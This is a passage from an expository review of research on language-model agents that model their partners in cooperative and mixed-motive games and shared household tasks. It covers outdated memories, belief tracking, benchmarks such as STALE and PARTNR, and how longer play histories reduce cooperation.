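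*SAGE*, an agent for card and dice games by Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), estimates the opponent's style, such as greedy or conservative, once from all past games and once from the last ten, then weights the two estimates 85% and 15%. Chen and colleagues tested it in three zero-sum games where opponents changed style at game 20 of 40. After the change, SAGE won more than a version with a Bayesian estimate and no recent window: 19 points to 17 in a small poker game, 24 to 10 in Liar's Dice and 236 to 46 in the bidding game Goofspiel. In Goofspiel it was already ahead 62 to 11 before the change, so faster adaptation can't explain the whole gap. The weighting also limits adaptation, because if the long-term estimate gives the old style a probability of 100%, ten games of clear evidence for a new style raise that style's probability to only 15%.

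### When the players want different outcomes

In the cooperative tasks, it doesn't matter which player adapts to the other. Suppose instead that different choices in the A-or-B game give 8 points to the player at A and 2 to the player at B, while equal choices still give nothing. Players of all three orders reason as before. An order-1 partner who starts at A stays there. The adaptive agent works this out after one round and moves to B, because 2 points are better than 0. Over 15 rounds the agent earns 28 points and its partner 112. The agent's estimate is correct and its reply is the best available, but a partner who knew how the agent worked would have good reason to imitate an order-1 player.

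Conflicting interests also give the deeper reasoner an advantage. In the simulations by Alon and colleagues, the deceptive sender kept between 40% and 70% more than the receiver expected. An agent whose list of experts ends at order 2 has no correct model of an order-3 partner. According to *Mind Your Theory* (2024), reasoning that is too shallow can miss malicious intent, while reasoning too deeply about a cooperative partner can create false beliefs of harm. Sometimes greater depth is useful in itself. *Negotiating with other minds* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2017) found that order-1 reasoning helped only a little and order-2 reasoning helped greatly in simulated negotiations where the players didn't know each other's interests.

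Estimating a partner's depth may be harder in such games too. Zhang and Sarkar gave four language models 30 past moves by a player and asked for the best reply. One game was a mixed-motive bargaining game in which each player demands part of a total of 20, and demanding too much lowers a player's payoff. The models found the right reply in less than 3% of trials, compared with 49–88% when the prompt described the other player's depth. They could evidently do much of the nested reasoning but couldn't infer the depth from the past moves. Mu and colleagues at least avoid leaving that inference to the model, because they use ordinary code to count errors.

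How much the slow forgetting matters depends on whether partners change their depth of reasoning. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) had models from the older Qwen 2.5 family play ten rounds of a public goods game, in which each player gains by letting the others pay into a common pot. People's contributions fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose. Teo concludes that the models keep a fixed level of reasoning throughout a game. If so, an undiscounted record would work well with these models as partners but poorly with humans. The evidence is indirect, though, because contributions could also stay steady if the models had no reason to revise their view of the others.

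## Household robots: outdated maps and compulsory predictions about the partner

In a shared house, each agent's map becomes outdated whenever the other moves something out of its sight, even though the partner's depth of reasoning may stay the same throughout. Szlatincsán and colleagues measured how much this hinders pairs of language-model agents doing housework, and whether making each agent predict its partner helps. The two agents share one goal.

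The chores come from *PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 100,000 tasks in simulated homes. A typical instruction is to bring two cups to the kitchen, fill them and take them to the dining table. Two separately controlled agents needed 3,295 steps on average, compared with 2,519 for one agent working alone. The paired agents often repeated each other's work. People needed fewer steps in pairs than alone (2,370 compared with 3,047).

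### Two agents with separate maps

One agent plays a person and the other a robot. Only the simulated person can clean, fill, pour or switch things on and off. Both know the rooms and furniture from the start but have to find the objects. In the original benchmark, the robot could also see what the person saw. Szlatincsán and colleagues removed this access, so each agent's map depends on its own view.

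Their update rule adds every object in view to the map, or moves it to where the agent now sees it. The rule has no step for deleting an object that has gone. Taken literally, if an agent sees a cup on a table and later finds the table empty, the cup stays on its map until the agent sees it somewhere else.

The researchers then switched three kinds of help on and off independently, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations:

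- Partner's activity: while the agents are in the same room, each receives a short description of what the other is doing, such as "Picking apple_0". It also adds the objects its partner can currently see to its own map. When they are apart, it learns only that the partner is in another room.
- Synchronised records: when the agents meet, the harness corrects every object that either of them knows about on both maps. This amounts to keeping the more recent of their two records, because only the agents move things. The agents don't learn who saw or moved an object.
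- Compulsory prediction: each time an agent chooses an action, it first has to write down its partner's next one.

They ran all eight combinations on the same 1,000 tasks with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 70B, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and DeepSeek V3.2. Both agents in a pair used the same model.

### Less wasted effort and shorter episodes

The table gives the results without compulsory prediction. Wasted effort is the share of actions that rearranged objects unnecessarily.

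| Model | Measure | No help | Activity | Records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Wasted effort | 62.3% | 58.5% | 69.6% | 58.5% |
| | Steps | 4,214 | 4,022 | 4,914 | 3,781 |
| Llama 70B | Wasted effort | 39.4% | 36.5% | 43.0% | 36.5% |
| | Steps | 3,056 | 3,425 | 3,041 | 3,095 |
| Gemini | Wasted effort | 44.3% | 33.0% | 38.2% | 33.3% |
| | Steps | 4,118 | 3,193 | 3,081 | 2,911 |
| DeepSeek | Wasted effort | 38.2% | 28.1% | 34.8% | 27.5% |
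| | Steps | 3,857 | 3,112 | 2,951 | 2,794 |

Seeing the partner's activity reduced wasted effort for every model, most of all for Gemini and DeepSeek. Synchronised records shortened these two models' episodes by about a quarter. Szlatincsán and colleagues conclude that seeing the partner mainly improves the quality of the work and that synchronised records mainly save time, but seeing the partner also cut Gemini's steps by 22%, almost as much as the 25% from synchronised records. This may be partly because the activity condition also passes on some information about objects.

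Neither kind of help changed the success rates of the three larger models by more than 1.5 points. Outdated maps seem to have slowed these agents without making them fail.

A control experiment with the two Llama models supports this. When both agents always had a complete and correct map, episodes became 43% shorter. The success rate of the 70B model barely changed, from 76.0% to 76.9%, and its wasted effort fell only from 39.4% to 35.6%. Outdated maps therefore did not cause most of the duplicated work. Two agents with perfect maps can still both decide to fetch the same plate. The 43% reduction is also larger than the effect of outdated records alone, because a complete map saves the agents from searching for objects they have never seen. With the 70B model, the first pickup alone came 500 to 700 steps sooner.

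### Updates without a source

Synchronising records lowered the success rate of the smallest model, Llama 8B, from 60.9% to 54.3%, and the model wasted more effort than in any other condition. Szlatincsán and colleagues' explanation is that it failed to attribute changes on its map to its partner's actions. After a meeting, a plate may suddenly appear on the agent's map, or jump from the table to the counter. An agent that knows its partner is clearing the table can work out why and leave the plate alone. Otherwise, the plate looks like one more object to deal with, and both agents may go for it.

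Two results fit this explanation. When the model was also shown its partner's activity, its success rate rose to 62.3%, its highest in this part of the study. Compulsory prediction, which requires the model to predict what the partner is doing with the objects, cut wasted effort from 69.6% to 62.7% when records were synchronised but the partner's activity was hidden.

The control experiment is harder to reconcile with this explanation. Objects also moved on the map there without any sign of who had moved them, yet the 8B model reached 64.7% without information about its partner's activity, so a missing source can't be the whole problem. Perhaps the model can handle a steady stream of changes but not many at once after a meeting. The researchers suggest labelling each shared record with its source, which would be a simple way to test their explanation, but they haven't tried it.

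### Prediction at every step

Compulsory prediction is the simplest possible rule for when to consult a model of the partner, since the agent makes a prediction every time it plans. Each agent made between 8 and 22 predictions in an average episode, depending on the model and the condition. This required no additional calls because the agent gives its prediction and action in the same answer, but the longer answers contributed to a 9–60% increase in running time.

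Success rates fell in 15 of the 16 comparisons, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. Each cell shows the rate without prediction, then with it.

| Model | No help | Activity | Records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 58.8 → 56.6 | 54.3 → 56.2 | 62.3 → 57.2 |
| Llama 70B | 76.0 → 72.9 | 76.2 → 72.5 | 76.9 → 72.1 | 77.5 → 72.8 |
| Gemini | 80.4 → 76.0 | 81.2 → 79.1 | 79.9 → 75.8 | 81.1 → 78.6 |
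| DeepSeek | 82.3 → 75.2 | 83.6 → 78.4 | 82.2 → 75.6 | 82.4 → 80.0 |

The average change was a loss of 3.9 points. The one gain, 1.9 points for Llama 8B, is smaller than the standard error of the difference. A few of the losses are also within their standard errors or close to them, but the consistency of the results is hard to attribute to chance. If the 16 comparisons were independent, a split this uneven would occur by chance about once in 2,000 tries. They aren't fully independent, since they reuse the same models and tasks, but prediction also lowered success in all four comparisons with complete maps.

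Szlatincsán and colleagues attribute the losses to premature commitment, in which an agent acts on its guess about the partner instead of on what it sees. For example, if the robot predicts that the person will take the cup to the kitchen, it treats the cup as dealt with and goes to look for the plates. If the person had other plans, the cup may stay where it is until the end of the episode.

Wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, so agents that made predictions mostly got in each other's way less. The extra failures must therefore have come from something other than duplicated work, such as jobs that each agent left to the other. This explanation fits Gemini and DeepSeek, for which wasted effort fell every time, but not Llama 70B, for which it rose in three of four conditions.

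Predicting should also reduce success less as the predictions get better, and for DeepSeek it did. Its robot correctly named the kind of action its partner would take next 18.7% of the time with no help, 24.4% with synchronised records, 28.0% when it could see the partner's activity and 31.5% with both. The drop in success shrank in the same order, from 7.1 points to 6.6, 5.2 and 2.4. Gemini followed this pattern loosely, and the Llama models didn't follow it at all.

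The prediction condition also had a longer prompt than the baseline, with a description of the partner's possible actions, and the model had to fit its reasoning about two agents into at most 250 tokens (word fragments) per answer. Worse planning could therefore explain some of the losses, even if no agent relied on a wrong guess. Having the agent choose its own action before predicting its partner's would help to separate the effects of worse planning and wrong guesses. The experiment compared only prediction at every step with no prediction, so occasional prediction, for instance only when both agents are near the same object, might still help.

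### Recognising an action and foreseeing one

Szlatincsán and colleagues scored every prediction twice, once accepting either the partner's current or next action and once accepting only the next. For example, if an agent sees the partner carrying a cup across the living room to a table and predicts "walk to the table", the prediction is correct only under the first score, because the partner is already walking there and will next put the cup down.

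Under the strict rule, the share of predictions that named the right kind of action fell by an average of 16 percentage points, more than a third of the lenient score. The best strict result with ordinary maps was 35.4%, or 23.2% if the agent also had to name the right objects and places. Even agents with a complete map never exceeded 45.9%, so the predictions an agent relies on are usually wrong.

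The choice of scoring rule can also change the conclusion. When Llama 70B had a complete map, letting the robot see its partner's activity raised its lenient score from 57.0% to 65.6%, which suggests a better model of the partner. But its strict score barely moved, from 43.8% to 43.5%, because the robot had become better at recognizing what its partner was doing but not at predicting what the partner would do next.

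How often an agent mentions its partner is also a poor measure. Models that mentioned the partner more often also succeeded more often when they were not required to make predictions about it. But when DeepSeek was required to make these predictions, it mentioned the partner at almost every step and its success rate fell.

### Predictions that the partner can correct

Prediction has done better in some other cooperative tasks. In *Collaborative Belief Reasoning with LLMs for Efficient Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) built household agents that predict each other's plans to decide whether to send a message. If an agent expects both of them to search the same room, it messages its partner, who can correct the guess before either acts on it. The agents in the PARTNR experiment couldn't check their predictions this way. On one set of chores, removing the component that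 makes these predictions raised the average number of steps from 52 to 68. That component also updates the agents' beliefs, so the result doesn't isolate the value of prediction.

The effect of compulsory predictions can also depend on the model. In *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026), three agents supplied a city's districts with food, medicine and security. In some runs, they wrote down predictions of the others' actions before every move. GPT-4o kept the districts healthy with or without predictions. Llama 3.1 8B did better with them, but the weaker models often made false predictions that disrupted coordination.

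### One run, perfect perception and a shared goal

Szlatincsán and colleagues ran each combination only once. The standard error of each success rate is 1.2 to 1.6 points, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any one comparison.

Their agents also recognised every object in view and carried out every action without error. In the original benchmark, Chang and colleagues found that replacing perfect perception with a map built from camera images cut success from 57% to 30%. If agents using such maps synchronised their records, one agent's mistakes could spread to the other.

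The simulated person was also a language model. In tests by Chang and colleagues, real people compensated for the robot's mistakes, and the human-robot teams completed 91–92% of tasks but needed 13–40% more steps than a person working alone.

The household agents' shared goal is the most important difference from mixed-motive games. The harness took the synchronised records from the simulator, so neither agent could withhold or falsify one. A partner with competing interests might report that a resource is gone when it isn't. Agents in mixed-motive games could also leave jobs to their partners more often. In housework, wrongly expecting the partner to do a job hurts both agents, but in a public goods game an agent keeps its own contribution by leaving the work to others, so even a correct prediction can lower cooperation.

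### Written beliefs about the world

The idea of giving agents an explicit record of their beliefs is older than these experiments. In *Theory of Mind for Multi-Agent Collaboration via Large Language Models* (Li, Chong and colleagues, 2023), three agents had to search five connected rooms for bombs and defuse them by cutting coloured wires in the right order. The agents shared one score. Each saw only its own room and its teammates' positions, and learned what its teammates had done only if they reported it. The agents remembered only the rules and the last two rounds.

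With so little memory, agents running on GPT-4 went looking for bombs the team had already defused and made up wire sequences they had never inspected. The researchers then had each agent keep a written belief state that listed the known bombs, their sequences, everyone's tools and the connections between rooms. The model revised the belief state after every observation and received it again when it planned.

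| | Without belief state | With belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds to finish (maximum 30) | 28.3 | 12.3 |
| Valid actions | 71.8% | 86.1% |
| Correct about what a teammate knows | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Correct about what a teammate thinks the agent knows | 64.3% | 69.4% |

These are averages of only three trials, but the difference in speed is large. The agents with a belief state were almost as fast as a team trained for the task by reinforcement learning, which needed 11 rounds.

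The page solved the problem of forgetting, but it didn't protect the agents from false information. In one case, an agent called Alpha announced that it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach from where it was. The researchers then asked an agent with a belief state whether a teammate would think Alpha knew what was in Room 8, and the agent overlooked that Alpha had never arrived. The page had no entries for what teammates believed, although Li and colleagues proposed adding them. Their published sample page also has no dates beside its entries, so if a teammate defuses a bomb without reporting it, the old entry looks as reliable as a new one.

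A correct observation doesn't guarantee a correct belief either. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Wang, Leong and colleagues (2026) studied agents working alone that ignored what they had just seen, such as one that kept searching for a knife after seeing it on a table. They examined 100 such cases by asking the model yes-or-no questions before and after the observation. The agents had formed a strong wrong belief as soon as they acted, and on average the observation weakened that belief but did not overturn it. Adding a description of the true situation to the prompt corrected the belief and raised the success rate.

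Their remedy has the agent write down what it expected to see, compare this with what it saw, and then revise its written beliefs. With DeepSeek V3.2 and the same general type of planner as in the PARTNR experiment, success rose by 0.7 to 3.1 points. Small models trained to use the method often gained much more. The model writes its expectation with the new observation already in the prompt, so the expectation is not a true forecast. The useful part may be the explicit comparison. Agents in the PARTNR experiment had to make predictions and kept their old guesses in the prompt, but nothing required them to check whether the guesses had come true. BayesBeliefAgent, by contrast, interrupts its plan when the partner contradicts its estimate.

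## STALE and related tests: does an agent notice that a memory has expired?

An agent can check a memory against the world only when it looks again. Until then, it has to judge the memory by its age. If a fact stops being true at a constant rate λ per step, the probability that it has survived Δ steps is

e^(−λΔ)

With λ = 0.02, an observation made 50 steps ago is still true with probability 0.37, and the probability falls below one half after 35 steps. Different kinds of facts need different rates. A wall has a λ of zero, while a box next to a partner who is collecting that colour might have a λ of 0.2, which leaves about a 2% chance that it is still there after 20 steps. An agent can roughly estimate these rates by checking its record for how often things were still in place when it returned.

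### A missing box as evidence about the partner

The age of a sighting also affects what an agent should conclude when something has gone. Take the Prisoner's Dilemma on a map, in which players collect red boxes to defect. The agent once saw a red box, comes back and finds it missing, and knows that it didn't take the box itself. As an illustration with invented rates, suppose that a red box disappears at a rate of 0.04 per step if the partner is a defector and 0.01 otherwise, and that the agent considers both equally likely beforehand. The probability that the box has gone after Δ steps is 1 − e^(−λΔ), and Bayes' rule gives these results:

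| Box last seen | Chance it is gone if partner is a defector | Chance it is gone otherwise | Probability of a defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps ago | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.79 |
| 50 steps ago | 0.86 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 100 steps ago | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| 300 steps ago | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.51 |

After 300 steps the box would almost certainly be gone with either kind of partner, so its absence is hardly evidence. An agent that ignores the timestamp and treats every sighting as recent would put the probability of a defector at 79%. After finding three such boxes missing, it would put the probability at 98%, when the correct figure is 54%, and it might start punishing a partner it knows almost nothing about.

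Throwing away old sightings would also be a mistake. If the box is still there after 5 steps, the probability of a defector falls only to 0.46, but after 300 steps it falls to about one in 8,000, because a defector would almost certainly have taken the box by then.

In the actual game, boxes grow back after about 60 steps on average, which makes both conclusions less extreme. With the same rates, for a box last seen 300 steps ago, the probability that the partner is a defector is 0.65 if the box is now missing and 0.32 if it is present. These figures reflect only that fewer red boxes are standing at any moment when the partner is a defector, and the old sighting no longer affects them.

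Hypothetical Minds stores the timestamps needed for such a calculation, but it gives the language model only a general warning that old sightings may be wrong. Most of the tests below measure a simpler skill, noticing when newer information has made an old memory outdated, and none of them require the calculation.

### Four hundred silent changes

Chao and colleagues built STALE from 400 scenarios in which a user's later message makes an earlier one outdated without contradicting it. In one example, a user enjoys cycling to work every day and months later mentions breaking a leg while playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant should no longer suggest a bicycle commute. Language models wrote the scenarios and human experts checked them. In each scenario, the two messages are part of a chat history of up to 150,000 tokens, most of it about other things.

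Each scenario comes with three questions, which the researchers call probes:

- State resolution asks directly whether the old fact still holds, for example whether the user still cycles to work.
- Premise resistance builds the old fact into a request, such as a maintenance plan for the bicycle the user rides every day. The model should object to the premise.
- Implicit policy adaptation is an ordinary request that mentions neither message, such as a commuting plan for this week. The model has to take the injury into account unprompted.

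In Type I scenarios, both messages concern the same attribute. For example, a user who lives in Seattle later sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In Type II scenarios, the change affects a different attribute, as when a broken leg rules out cycling. The table lists the percentage of correct answers. LightMem and CUPMem are memory systems running on GPT-4o mini.

| System | Overall | Direct: Type I | Direct: Type II | Premise: Type I | Premise: Type II | Request: Type I | Request: Type II |
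|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2 | 92.0 | 69.0 | 30.0 | 14.0 | 71.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 31.3 | 76.0 | 42.0 | 4.0 | 3.5 | 39.0 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.4 | 41.0 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 42.0 | 23.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.7 | 35.0 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 29.0 | 17.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 14.6 | 36.0 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 9.8 | 20.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 |
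| GPT-4o mini | 8.7 | 30.0 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 1.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.6 | 6.5 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| LightMem | 17.8 | 52.5 | 21.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 23.5 | 7.5 |
| CUPMem | 68.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 | 78.0 | 75.0 | 32.0 | 43.0 |

Chao and colleagues published these scores in May 2026, so they are weak evidence about models released since. The differences between the columns are more informative than the ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always recognised a Type I change when asked directly, but it went along with the outdated premise 70% of the time. Qwen3.5 27B answered 76% of direct Type I questions correctly but acted on the change in only 39% of ordinary requests. Nearly every system did worse when the change had to carry over from one attribute to another.

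Some of the failures on premise questions may be reasonable. When the user says in a request that they ride every day, that is more recent than their message about the broken leg, so a model could conclude that they have recovered. That can't explain the low scores on ordinary requests, in which the user makes no claim about cycling.

LightMem usually retrieved the new message but often failed anyway. It retrieved the message for 78% of the direct and premise questions and 68% of the ordinary requests. When it did, it still failed 56% of direct questions, 99% of premise questions and 79% of ordinary requests. The main problem began when LightMem stored the new message. In 61% of cases, the outdated entry was among the three most similar ones, but LightMem judged only 3% of those outdated entries to need an update.

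Chao and colleagues designed CUPMem to make this decision when new information arrives. For each old entry that the information might affect, a language model decides whether to keep it, mark it as stale, replace it or mark its current value as unknown. The system also searches related areas, so news that the user has moved house triggers a check of their commute. CUPMem raised GPT-4o mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from direct questions and false premises. On ordinary requests, it scored 32% and 43%, well below Gemini 3.1 Pro without any memory system. It also relies on a list of attributes that its designers wrote in advance.

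STALE has no questions about old memories that remain valid, so it doesn't penalize a system for rejecting them. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures both how often a system keeps outdated memories and how often it loses valid ones. In its test, one agent leaves a team of five, the others change the shared plan, and the agent returns with its old memories. Restoring all of them brought back every outdated item, while erasing them lost every valid one. The TRACE method checks each memory against the changes made during the absence. It kept 93–98% of the valid information available and rejected 98–99% of the invalid information, but brought no consistent gain on another benchmark where the updates were explicit. An agent that meets an old partner after a long gap faces a similar choice about which memories to trust, but it has no record of what has changed.

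### Storing more than one conclusion

Storing a single conclusion can prevent an agent from discovering that the conclusion is wrong. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that gets several timeouts from an online service and records that the service has failed. The agent then avoids the service, so it never finds out that the problem was temporary. The paper's system, BeliefMem, stores both explanations, that the service has failed and that the problem is temporary, each with a probability, and shows them to the agent together.

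When new evidence supports a conclusion with probability p, BeliefMem updates it by the rule

p ← 1 − (1 − p)(1 − s)

where s is the language model's rating of how strong the evidence is. Evidence of strength 0.5 thus raises a probability of 0.7 to 0.85. The maximum is 0.99. If the evidence supports a competing conclusion instead, the old one drops to 0.25, however much evidence had accumulated for it.

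That fixed drop would work badly with a noisy partner. After 30 rounds of cooperation, "this partner cooperates" would have a score of 0.99. One accidental defection would cut it to 0.25 and add "this partner defects" to the memory with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. The next cooperative move would reverse the two scores. Liao and colleagues describe these numbers as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

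BeliefMem uses age only when choosing which entries to retrieve. An old entry is less likely to reach the prompt, but if it does, it keeps its original probability. The ageing formula would lower the probability itself. *FadeMem* (2026) describes a system slightly closer to that formula. When a new entry contradicts an old one, the old one loses strength exponentially with the age gap, up to a limit.

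Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on questions about long conversations and on household tasks in a text-based simulator. On the conversation questions, it scored 42.4 for word overlap with the correct answers. The best competing system they ran scored 35.2, though its officially reported score was 41.0. On the household tasks, BeliefMem succeeded 58.7% of the time with its full memory and 59.9% with half of it. The next-best system succeeded 54.0% of the time, and an agent without memory 22.4%.

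Replacing BeliefMem's probabilities with single conclusions cut success on household tasks to 28.7%. The drop probably overstates the value of the probabilities, because the next-best system also stores single conclusions and does far better. A more direct test planted strongly wrong conclusions in the memory. BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as a memory with single conclusions did, and took fewer than five steps on average.

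### Tracing what depended on an expired fact

Another possible remedy for the Type II failures in STALE is to record what each conclusion depends on. *PACMI* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) links memories in a graph. One link might show that a hotel's availability supports a recommendation, and another that a booking plan uses the recommendation. When the agent learns that the hotel is sold out, PACMI keeps all three memories but marks the old availability as superseded, the recommendation as needing verification, and the plan as historical. A separate check looks for outdated premises in each question before the model answers.

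On 300 questions, PACMI made 3 errors and the best competing method made 29. Almost all of the difference came from questions with an outdated premise, where PACMI scored 97% and the competitor 71%. Removing the premise check raised PACMI's errors from 3 to 50, while removing the tracing of dependent memories raised them to 11, an increase that could be due to chance (p = 0.057).

Tracing had little opportunity to help on this benchmark. Each case had only six old memories, and five entries fitted in the prompt, so the model could usually work out the consequences itself. The researchers also supplied the links by hand, whereas an agent that has to infer them from text will miss some.

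A game-playing agent might get these links more easily. The harness puts a hypothesis about the partner in the prompt when it asks for a plan, so it could store the hypothesis with the plan. If the hypothesis "always cooperates" later failed, the harness could discard both it and the plan to exploit the partner. Nobody has tested this in a game.

The PACMI experiment also tested a method that overwrites old memories with new ones. It answered only 42% of questions about the past correctly, while PACMI got all of them right. In a game, an agent needs old records to predict a partner who, like Sally when her marble was moved, missed a change.

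### When the old and new facts are both in the prompt

Keeping old records hurts performance if the model then has to choose between versions. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with numbered statements. The instructions stated that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one about the same fact. For example, if an early statement is that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one is that Thomas Kyd wrote it, the correct answer is Kyd.

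For each of 74 questions, the researchers first gave the model the newest statement with three unrelated ones. They then replaced one unrelated statement with the obsolete version. Accuracy fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 100% to 87.8% for the larger and newer Qwen3 14B. All 50 answers that changed from correct to wrong, across both models, matched the obsolete statement.

Qwen2.5's accuracy fell from 45% to 32% when the limit on retrieved statements was raised from 64 to 512 tokens, even though the prompt always included the newest statement. Agents that read long records of past moves may have the same problem.

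However, the updates mostly replaced true statements with false ones. For example, one update makes Harare the capital of France. The models may therefore have relied on what they learned in training, regardless of the order of the statements. An agent has not learned a stranger's strategy in training, so old records may mislead it less.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) used real changes instead, such as a cyclist moving to a new team. It compared two memory systems that always put the same statement first, but one also included older versions further down the list. Without dates, Qwen2.5 14B answered 98.3% of questions correctly from the list without older versions and 32.7% from the list with them. When the prompt showed the year of each statement, Qwen scored 98.3% with both lists. For GLM-4.6, adding dates raised the score on the list with older versions from 68.4% to 95.7%.

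These results support putting timestamps in an agent's prompt. Timestamps are enough to show which of two conflicting records is newer, but to judge whether a single record still holds, the agent also needs to know roughly how quickly such facts change.

Poikarayil and colleagues left the choice of version to the language model and didn't compare it with a fixed rule. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, made that comparison on the same kind of task with GPT-4o mini. These are the average scores:

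| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% |
| Model lists all matching statements, then picks the newest | 76.0% |
| Model lists all matching statements, then code picks the newest | 78.0% |

Most of the gain came from listing the candidates before choosing, although the direct method also used a different prompt and more random output. Using code instead of the model for the final choice added only two points. On questions about long chat histories, the method with listing and code got 26 of 45 right and the direct method got 29, so the advantage may be limited to tidy, numbered facts. Game records are closer to the tidy case because the harness already stores each encounter in a fixed format, so code could list and sort them without calling a model.

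### An outdated map next to a correct one

*When Memory Lies* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) comes closest to the conditions of a game. Its agent crosses an eight-by-eight grid of ice with a memory that labels every cell as safe or as a deadly hole. Some cells change before the agent sets out, but the prompt shows the current grid in full, so the agent could ignore its memory. The table below gives the share of 250 runs that ended in a hole when about 14% of the labels were wrong.

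| Model | With outdated memory | After filtering the memory | Without memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.4% | 31.6% | 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 31.2% | 30.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 21.6% | 10.0% | 1.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 12.0% | 10.0% | 8.0% |

The filter has the model compare the memories, in batches of ten, with the current grid and drop those that no longer match. The filter helped every model, but none did better with filtered memory than with no memory. Giving GPT-4o a perfect list of the outdated labels did not detectably improve its results further. GPT-4o sometimes walked into a hole even after the filter had removed the false label.

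The comparison with no memory is harsher here than it would be in most games, because the agent could see everything and memory had nothing to add. In the Prisoner's Dilemma on a map, the agent's window covers only 25 of 345 cells, or 7%, so an agent without memory would know very little. An agent with memory couldn't filter most of its memories by looking, so it would have to judge them by age.

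### A partner can react, and a user's broken leg can't

These tests all concern users, facts or tasks, and none includes a rival player or measures cooperation. Some of the weaknesses found should still appear in games, because they come from how models use a prompt.

Accepting an outdated premise is probably the most relevant failure here. A planning prompt that describes the partner as a cooperator and asks for the best response takes the description for granted, just as a request for help maintaining a bicycle the user no longer rides assumes they still ride it. The model is likely to plan for a cooperator, even if recent defections appear elsewhere in the prompt. Testing the description before it enters the planning prompt is safer, as Hypothetical Minds does by scoring predictions. Recognising a change but failing to act on it also resembles the belief–action gap that Goel and colleagues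 measured in kitchens, where interrupting the old plan helped.

The rule that the newest record wins transfers less well. It works for a user's address, but a partner's latest move may be a mistake and their latest message a lie. The rule can cause errors even without rivals. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that a more cautious set of rules reduced wrong overwrites by 68% on one test and 45% on another, but left more conflicts undecided. An agent in a mixed-motive game could likewise wait for a second defection before revising its view of the partner, though the partner might exploit it in the meantime.

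The biggest difference is that the agent's own behaviour can keep an outdated belief looking true. A user's leg heals regardless of what the assistant remembers, but an agent in a game might conclude that a tit-for-tat partner is a defector, perhaps after a few accidental defections. If the agent then defects in every round, the partner copies it, and each new observation confirms the belief. Comparing the memory with the latest evidence won't reveal the mistake, because the two agree.

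The agent can find out only by cooperating. With the usual payoffs and ten rounds left, continued mutual defection earns it 10 points. If it cooperates and the partner plays tit-for-tat, it gets 0 once and then 3 in each of the other nine rounds, for a total of 27. If the partner is a defector, two cooperative moves are enough to show this, and the agent loses 2 points by making them. The test is therefore worthwhile if the agent gives tit-for-tat a probability above 2/19, or about 11%. An agent would have reason to cooperate if it had stored tit-for-tat as an alternative with a probability of 0.25, but not if it had stored only "defector".

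## The Memory Curse: longer records of play and falling cooperation

In *The Memory Curse*, published in May 2026, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Michigan and Harvard University varied how much past play language-model agents could see. In most settings, the agents cooperated less when they could see more of it. A long list of defections in its prompt gives an agent little reason to test whether its partner would cooperate.

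### Four dilemmas and nine history lengths

Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. Before each move, the prompt listed everyone's moves and payoffs from the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. It also gave the chance of another round as 99% and included instructions to maximise long-run total payoff and to write out reasoning before choosing. The researchers ran every combination of seven models, four games and nine history lengths three times.

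- Prisoner's Dilemma: two cooperators get 200 points each and two defectors 100 each. A lone defector gets 300 and its partner nothing.
- Public goods game: each of three players keeps 1 point or pays it into a pot, which grows by half and is shared equally. Everyone gets 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does, but contributing returns only 0.5 to the contributor.
- Traveler's Dilemma: two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. Equal claims are paid in full. Otherwise both get the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Only a claim of 5 counts as cooperation.
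- Trust Game: two cooperators get 10 each and two defectors 4 each. One player gets 20 by defecting against a cooperator, who gets nothing. If the roles are reversed, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator 2.

In theory, cooperation should be easy to sustain in all four games. With grim partners, steady cooperation is the better choice when the chance of another round exceeds (T − R)/(T − P), where T is the payoff for exploiting them, R the payoff for mutual cooperation and P the payoff for mutual defection. This threshold is 25% in the Traveler's Dilemma, 50% in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the public goods game, and at most 63% in the Trust Game.

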